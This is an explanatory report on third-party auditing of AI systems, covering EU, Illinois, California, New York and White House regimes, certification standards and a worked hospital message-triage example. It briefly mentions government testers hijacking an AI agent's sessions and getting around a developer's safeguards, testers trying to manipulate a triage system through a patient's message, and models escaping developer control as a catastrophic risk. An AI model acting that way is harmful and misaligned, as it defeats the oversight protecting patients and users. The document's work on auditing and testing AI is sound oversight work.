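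The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates by postponing the original ones by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the aim was to give businesses time to understand standards, guidelines and assessment procedures, many of which are still unfinished. The amendment also removed machinery from the list of products that must meet the full set of high-risk rules, and it lets some notified bodies approved under other product laws start assessing AI while they wait for approval under the AI Act.

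The Act's criteria cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. If the hospital were in the EU, the Act would not limit the system to 1 missed urgent message in 1,000. It would require the supplier to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, so the hospital would at least have a claim to check.

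The message system would probably count as a medical device, because nurses use its output to decide who needs care first. EU device law requires a notified body to check most such software, so the AI Act's duties would apply from August 2028. But the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency patient triage, and the supplier should get legal advice on whether sorting messages counts as such triage. If it does, the duties may apply eight months earlier.

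The benefit department's model would be on the stand-alone list, and its provider could assess it without an outside body. The provider signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and enters it in an EU database. It must also keep the technical file for regulators, who can demand to see it and fine companies that break the rules. The CE mark on a system like this is therefore the provider's own claim, backed by the threat of a fine, while on a diagnostic program it usually means that an outside body has examined the system too.

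### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models that could pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

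Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer that found none must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

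The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator could matter a great deal, because only a few hundred people outside the developers do this work full time. A developer might use the exception honestly, or might make its search fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's report on each model and could compare the terms offered with those that other developers' evaluators accepted, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

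### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The state senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the house voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

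The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

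The auditor has to report:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations with the reasons for them;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, published reports and truthful statements. The duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor would examine the developer's process for responding to incidents, because the framework must describe one. However, the Act does not expressly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident on time. A thorough auditor should check anyway, since an unreported incident would be good evidence that the process had failed.

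Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read this material on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to so many false reports in Gujarat.

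Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, which suggests they may obtain one in some cases, but it does not guarantee them one. The developer and its auditor could therefore be the only parties to read the full report.

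The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue and less than double the upper estimate for an AAL-1 audit ($600,000), so the fine alone gives a large company little reason to pay for a much deeper audit. Publicity may matter more than the fine. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. That risk also gives developers a reason to keep the auditor's wording mild.

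The first reports may take a while to appear, and the Act sets no date for them. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a voluntary audit beforehand to find problems early.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

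California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to much the same companies and also require them to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
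| People killed or seriously injured before a risk counts as catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California, New York and Illinois can all penalise a company that misrepresents its safety practices, but in California and New York someone must first discover the misrepresentation, perhaps through an employee's report or an incident. A developer there could stop running a promised test and go unnoticed for years, whereas an Illinois auditor would be expected to ask for the results.

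Disclosure is still useful because outsiders can compare a company's published promises with what happens. In the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi and others present disclosure as a way to produce evidence for better laws later, and say that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They also ask how detailed a framework should be, a practical question that affects auditors in Illinois. An auditor can check a company's conduct much more closely if the framework specifies the tests, the number of attempts and the score that would delay a release.

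### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, though according to its text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

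*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should then independently assess whether the controls work as intended, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports.

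The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
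| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company's minimum standards are not due until a month after the December deadlines, so it could meet those deadlines by signing a contract with an auditor who has nothing to audit yet. Hiring the auditor first could be useful if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but the auditor would then be reviewing their own advice.

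The White House's description of the job is also ambiguous. Its statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an internal team and an external auditor that will "monitor model safety", but the accord itself calls for the auditor to assess the company's controls. Daily monitoring is part of the company's work, and an auditor should examine how well the company does it.

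Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments published so far also let each company set its own standards and don't require anyone to publish the results. A company could meet the accord's deadline by hiring a weak auditor and showing the report only to its directors. If it hired a strong auditor, gave it wide access and published the report, the accord would have produced something close to the Illinois audit a year early.

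The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit because it is voluntary. SB 315 lets developers comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits and are at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a law requiring independent checks on frontier developers. On 2 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) set out a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first part covers the governance of frontier AI. It had no bill number and, as a discussion draft, places no duties on anyone.

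The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. It has not become law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

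The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing support for outside assessment among policymakers, companies and campaigners. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A federal law could settle who must be assessed and who pays, but it could not make a poor test informative. If the law named particular tests, it might keep them in use after better ones appeared.

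### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer or supplier with no legal duty to be audited may still want a certificate to show customers. ISO/IEC 42001 is the most widely recognised standard for this purpose, but the certificate covers an organisation's management system, not the safety of its products.

The certifier reads the organisation's documents, then visits or interviews staff to see whether they follow what is written. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year. A certifier would ask the message system's supplier whether it had assessed the risk of missed messages, chosen controls and reviewed how they worked.

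Standards also apply to certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including requirements for impartiality and staff competence. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, such as what their auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. The time requirement helps certifiers resist customers who want the cheapest and quickest audit.

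An accreditation body can then check the certifier. In September 2025, UKAS was observing certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, and another 12 had applied. UKAS examines the certifier and the certifier examines the supplier's management, but neither check requires anyone to measure how often the supplier's system fails.

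Before relying on a certificate, the hospital should check three details:

- whether its scope includes the team that builds the message system;
- whether a recognised body has accredited the certifier for this particular standard;
- which controls the supplier left out, and its reasons, which the standard requires it to record.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a system is presumed to meet the requirements if its provider has followed standards written for that purpose and officially listed by the EU, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The work behind a certificate can still help, because a provider that already records its risks and tests will find it easier to put together the technical file.

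### Joining SOC 2 to tests of AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to certifying a product. The company also works on insurance for agents. The standard's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, and certification includes technical tests of how the agent behaves. In 2026, customers could buy AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, with retesting every quarter.

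AIUC-1 testers would try to manipulate the message system with a patient's message, a test that SOC 2 does not include. A supplier can prepare for both at once because they require many of the same records.

Quarterly retesting is a clear improvement on an annual visit, but AI systems can change more often than every quarter. Suppose that, the day after a test, the supplier releases an update that raises the miss rate to 1 urgent message in 50. The hospital would receive about 2,500 urgent messages before the next test, and the system would miss about 50 of them. If the supplier released a new version every month, quarterly tests would cover only one version in three. The hospital should therefore ask which changes trigger an extra test.

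It should ask for the results as well as the certificate. A few hundred attacks each quarter could reveal an agent that often fails to resist them, but by the rule of three they are too few to support a claim as strict as the hospital's.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, which makes its law an early test of whether mandatory AI audits work. Employers that use software to score or screen applicants must have it independently audited each year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use it. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement.

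The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 25% and 20%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face a claim under discrimination law. The calculation doesn't cover age or disability, or show whether the tool chooses people who can do the job.

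*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some used no such software and others could decide for themselves that a manager's involvement put their software outside the definition. Since employers don't have to publish that decision, outsiders cannot distinguish an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

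An employer whose audit gives an embarrassing result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. So the published audits may come disproportionately from employers with good results, and averaging them would not show how biased hiring software is across the city.

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city was doing little to enforce the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

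The state's 17 cases were only potential violations, so they don't show how many of the companies broke the law. But the gap between 1 and 17 is too large for borderline judgements alone to explain. Relying on complaints was also a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants learn that software has screened them mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that breaks the law probably hasn't sent one.

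### Platform audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including the algorithms they use to recommend posts and videos. The largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks they create for society, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must aim for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance used in accounting, and reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A platform has one month from receiving the audit report to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them, and three months to publish the report.

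This mandate avoids New York's problem with scope because the Commission designates each platform by name. Anyone can check the list to see which reports are missing. The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. They included negative conclusions about major platforms, which shows that auditors will sometimes criticise the company paying them when the law requires a verdict and makes the company publish it.

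The audit criteria are a weakness because some of the legal duties are vague. A duty to keep a public archive of advertisements is fairly easy to audit, because an auditor can buy an advertisement and look for it in the archive. But platforms must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks such as harm to elections or to young people's health. The law does not specify how much harm is acceptable or how to measure it, so two careful auditors could reach different conclusions about the same platform.

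The effect of the audits is also hard to separate from that of the regulator. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, after an investigation that began a year before the first audit reports appeared. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, whereas penalties in New York City start at no more than $500. The published reports rarely show whether a platform repaired a fault because an auditor found it or because the platform feared what the Commission would do next.

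Illinois has copied one of the European law's strengths. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have done so, so outsiders will know whose audit reports to expect unless a developer fails to file. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. But the fines available to the Illinois attorney general are much smaller than those available to the Commission, and the law leaves developers to write much of the framework that auditors will check.

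## Reporting the result, acting on it and keeping it current

Several of these laws make companies publish something about an audit, but a published result can still omit details readers need to interpret it. A hospital manager who reads only that an AI system "passed an independent audit" can't tell which version the auditor examined, what counted as passing, or whether the supplier has changed the system since.

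### What a usable report contains

| The report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The claim and the criteria | Readers decide for themselves what "safe" means |
| The version and settings examined | A hospital relies on a result for a system it doesn't use |
| The level of assurance | A few interviews look like a full investigation |
| The access given and refused | Readers take silence about a subject as good news |
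| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readers can't allow for a motive to be lenient |
| The methods and findings, with their uncertainty | A lucky result looks like a solid one |
| The exclusions, with reasons | Readers stretch the conclusion to cover them |
| The conditions under which the conclusion lapses | People go on quoting it after the system has changed |

Brundage and colleagues would add the auditor's reasoning and recommendations. They also want a reason for each exclusion, so that readers can tell whether the auditor lacked time to examine a subject or the company refused access to it.

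Evaluation results need a numerical measure of uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

Reports often leave out the facts that readers need to judge the auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Seventeen reports, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, had nothing on selection or payment. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low-scoring report may describe excellent work.

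AI developers sometimes pay for the outside testing of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 developers' model reports. Developers had done 68% themselves, and they funded some of the outside testers who helped with the rest. Some developers also withhold test results. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share what it found.

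### Two summaries of one hospital audit

Suppose the auditor of the message system has finished, and the supplier puts this summary on its website:

> Independent experts have confirmed that our message system is safe. They tested it on thousands of real messages, and it did not miss any urgent ones. Our staff had followed our safety procedure in every release decision the experts sampled.

The auditor's own summary reads:

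> We tested version 3.2, with the alert score set at 0.50, on messages without photographs from adults writing in English. It marked all 2,995 urgent messages in a random sample from May to August. We have reasonable assurance that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such messages. We checked 59 of the 388 ordinary release decisions, chosen at random, and found no breach of procedure. We also checked all 12 emergency releases. In 4 of them, staff had skipped the test for missed messages. The supplier refused to show us its log of changes to the alert score, so we give no conclusion on whether the score stayed at 0.50. The hospitals chose us and paid us £100,000, and the supplier paid us nothing. This conclusion lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the supplier changes the model or the alert score, or a hospital accepts messages from a new group of patients.

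Apart from the word "safe", the supplier's summary contains nothing false, but it misleads by mentioning only the sample in which the auditor found no breach. It leaves out that staff skipped the test in a third of the emergency releases and that the supplier refused to hand over the log. Unlike the auditor's version, it gives a manager no reason to record the alert score every day.

### What to withhold, and from whom

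Some details can cause harm if misused. ISED advises evaluators to decide separately what to give the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For the message system, the decisions might look like this.

| Material | Public | Supplier | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that moves a message up the queue | A general description, after the repair | Everything, at once | Everything |
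| Test messages for future use | How many there are and how the panel graded them | Nothing | Everything |
| Patients' own words | Nothing | Only what a repair requires, without names | What the law allows |
| The supplier's code and training methods | A general description | Already has them | Everything relevant |
| Names of staff who spoke in confidence | Nothing | Nothing | Only if an investigation needs them |

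The supplier should not see the future test messages because it could train the system on them, even by accident. ISED adds that developers can use published test items to generate similar training data, so evaluators have to hold back a large share of a test to protect it. Technology can help keep test messages hidden from the supplier. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

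A full report can accompany a redacted one if the two have the same structure and the public version marks and explains every cut. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over cuts. METR used a similar arrangement for its study of four developers in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over that report.

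Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays an account from two people who knew about the negotiations. They said that until at least 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had recently promised to let them publish freely. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts.

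Developers need to check a draft audit report for secrets, but a right to approve the whole report would also let them withhold findings that are merely embarrassing. It would be safer to let the developer object to particular passages, and to have the auditor state publicly whether anything cut would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

### What companies did about 179 serious findings

A published finding protects people only once someone acts on it. Casper, Singh and two co-authors tried to count how often companies do so in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and narrowed them down.

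| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86.0%) |

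A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed it. Only 25 findings received such a response. The researchers also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The coding treats a silent fix as no response. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 faults, the share still unfixed would be 43%. For that share to be below 10%, they would need to have quietly fixed at least 137. Outsiders cannot know how many they fixed. The coding could also understate the unfixed share, because a documented response can fail to work. Companies had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. Casper has also argued elsewhere for deeper audits, so it would be useful for a second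 team to code the same findings.

The study is therefore weak evidence that 86% of the faults remain, but good evidence that buyers usually can't find out whether a fault has been fixed. That is a serious problem in itself, because a hospital choosing a model needs to know whether last year's fault is still there. A company could tell the hospital in one sentence, by naming the finding, the repair and the first repaired version.

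The Belfer Center also compares evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and suggests that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. In the US, for example, when Food and Drug Administration inspectors list faults at a food or drug plant, the company has 15 working days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. In finance, the PCAOB publishes its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months.

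The National Transportation Safety Board may be the easiest model for AI evaluators to copy, because it has no power to order changes. It makes recommendations after crashes and publishes the status of each one until it closes the recommendation. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. AI evaluators could already publish a similar list, but they could not make developers respond without a law requiring it.

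### Repairs that followed outside tests

Developers sometimes fix the flaws that outsiders find. In 2025, US government testers showed that they could take over a ChatGPT Agent user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said that same year that government testers had found such a basic way around its safeguards that the company restructured them instead of blocking that one method.

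Both accounts come from the companies, which matters because outsiders cannot always verify what a company reports. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix, but the UK AI Security Institute could not verify that the final configuration worked.

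The best evidence that audits lead to improvements comes from repeat tests. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three face classification programs from *Gender Shades*. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that the first audit prompted the improvement, but there were no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos to compare, and the audited companies may have tuned their programs to a test they knew about.

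### Changes that call for a new review

A repair also changes the system, so the conclusion that prompted it may no longer hold. For the message system, the auditor and the hospitals could agree on these triggers.

| Change | Example | What lapses | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retrains it | The conclusion on missed messages | Run the old and new versions on the same messages |
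| Tools | The system can now book appointments | The conclusion on security and part of the safety case | Look for new hazards and attack the new tool |
| Filters and settings | The alert score goes from 0.50 to 0.60 | The conclusions on missed messages and false alarms | Recalculate both from stored scores |
| Users | Parents can write about their children | Nothing for adults, but there is no conclusion about children | Test on children's messages |
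| Surroundings | The hospital cuts the nurses' rota | The claim about waiting times | Repeat the pilot |

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. In its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that a provider's audit policies cover automated model updates, retraining and third-party software libraries. It also expects an independent assessment at least once a year.

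Brundage and colleagues would time reviews according to their subject. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should monitor settings and behaviour continuously. They want an assurance conclusion to lapse automatically after a material change, but admit that the field has not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. The parties should therefore agree on thresholds before the first change, since the supplier will later have a reason to call every change minor.

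### One update, step by step

Suppose the supplier announces version 3.3, which has a new model and can send patients a follow-up question. The conclusion on missed messages will lapse when version 3.3 goes live, but the conclusion on the release procedure will remain valid because the procedure is the same.

The hospital first runs both versions on three months of stored messages, about 2,500 of them urgent. Version 3.3 leaves 60 messages unmarked that version 3.2 had marked. The panel of nurses reads all 60 and finds 3 urgent ones, in which patients complained at length about a cancelled appointment before mentioning a symptom. Three misses in 2,500 is 1.2 in 1,000, already above the limit, so the hospital rejects the update.

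The supplier repairs the model and sends version 3.3.1, which marks all three. That is weak evidence, because the supplier knew which messages to fix. The hospital therefore asks three other hospitals to join it in running the new version silently for a month, while version 3.2 still controls the queue. The four hospitals receive about 3,300 urgent messages, and version 3.3.1 misses none. By the rule of three, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

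The panel has to grade these messages the same way it graded the old ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends keeping the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing versions. If the hospital had brought in a more lenient panel that month, the panel could have recorded fewer misses even if the model had not improved.

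The follow-up question needs its own review. An engineer notices that the system holds a patient's message back until the patient answers it, so a message from someone who has collapsed would never reach the queue. The hospital launches version 3.3.1 with the question switched off, and will reconsider using it once the supplier has changed the design and testers have attacked the new one.

### Monitoring, incidents and closing a finding

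Between reviews, the hospital can automatically record the version, the alert score, the number of messages entering and leaving the system, and the share it marks as urgent. The daily count of marked messages is a good way to spot a breakdown, such as a link that has stopped working, but it is nearly useless for detecting missed messages. If the miss rate rose from 1 to 20 in 1,000, the system would mark only about one fewer message every two days.

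The nurses who read the ordinary queue are the better detector. If the miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, they would find three or more missed messages in about one month in twenty. At half that rate, this would happen in fewer than one month in a hundred. The hospital could therefore investigate every miss and suspend the conclusion after the third in any month.

An incident can weaken the safety case even when the number of misses stays within the limit. Suppose that in November the system misses a message from a woman whose whole family has had headaches since the heating came on, which may mean carbon monoxide poisoning. The test ran from May to August, so it probably contained no such messages. One miss is well within the limit, but it casts doubt on the safety case's assumption that patients would write much as they did during the test. The hospital should search earlier winters' messages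 for similar cases, test the system on them and revise the claim if the system fails. Users and researchers elsewhere may notice a fault first, so the supplier also needs a public channel for reports. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that outside researchers can respond quickly to new problems.

Audit findings, like the mitigations in an impact assessment, need owners, deadlines and checks. Many lists of findings have only two statuses, open and closed, and a supplier can close a finding by saying that it has acted. Four statuses would be more informative: open, repair claimed, repair verified, and risk accepted by a named person. Based on the public evidence, the GPT-5.5 problem would still be at "repair claimed". In the hospital's audit, the finding about the four skipped tests should stay open until the auditor has checked the next few emergency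 releases, even if the supplier's new instructions look good.

### When checking becomes a ritual

An organisation can do all this and learn very little. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the classic account of how this happens. During the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended audit from company accounts to institutions such as hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that this expansion had far outpaced the evidence that audit worked.

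In Power's account, outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of medical care or teaching directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation responds by producing records that an auditor can check, and may come to care more about the records than about the work. The auditor issues a standard opinion that reassures people but contains little they could dispute. When a scandal shows that the auditor missed something, the public demands more auditing and seldom asks whether auditing could have found the problem. Power called these practices "rituals of verification".

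Much of this applies to AI. Certifying a management system means checking the supplier's own checks, and a manager who approves 30 test results in four minutes is producing records for an auditor. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in standards that turn into box-ticking, or that take years to update while AI changes within months. The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more radical objection. It argues that caution is warranted because experts disagree so widely about the risk of extinction, and that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies.

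Power, however, offered few measurements of whether audits changed anything, and the experiment in Gujarat has since shown that the same kind of audit can be uninformative under one set of incentives and informative under another. Records also have uses beyond satisfying an auditor. A hospital that logs its alert score, for example, can work out why it missed a message. Power still wanted some checking, and his earlier pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), favoured more local and face-to-face forms of accountability. Those may suit a school whose parents know the teachers, but a patient cannot get to know the developer of a model. Who bears the burden of proof depends on what happens when evidence is missing. The essay is right if a developer may release a model unless an evaluator proves it dangerous, but the burden is on the developer if release must wait until an auditor is satisfied.

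A reader can often tell a ritual from a real check by asking what result would have counted as a failure, and whether this auditor has ever reported one. An audit is more likely to be a ritual if the auditor examined only documents, if staff knew in advance which records the auditor would choose, or if the company wrote all the criteria. It is a good sign if the report contains something the company would have preferred to leave out, and if someone changed the system because of it. The hospital's nurses could apply a simpler test by asking what they now do differently because of the audit. If they have started writing down the alert score every morning, they have learned something from it.
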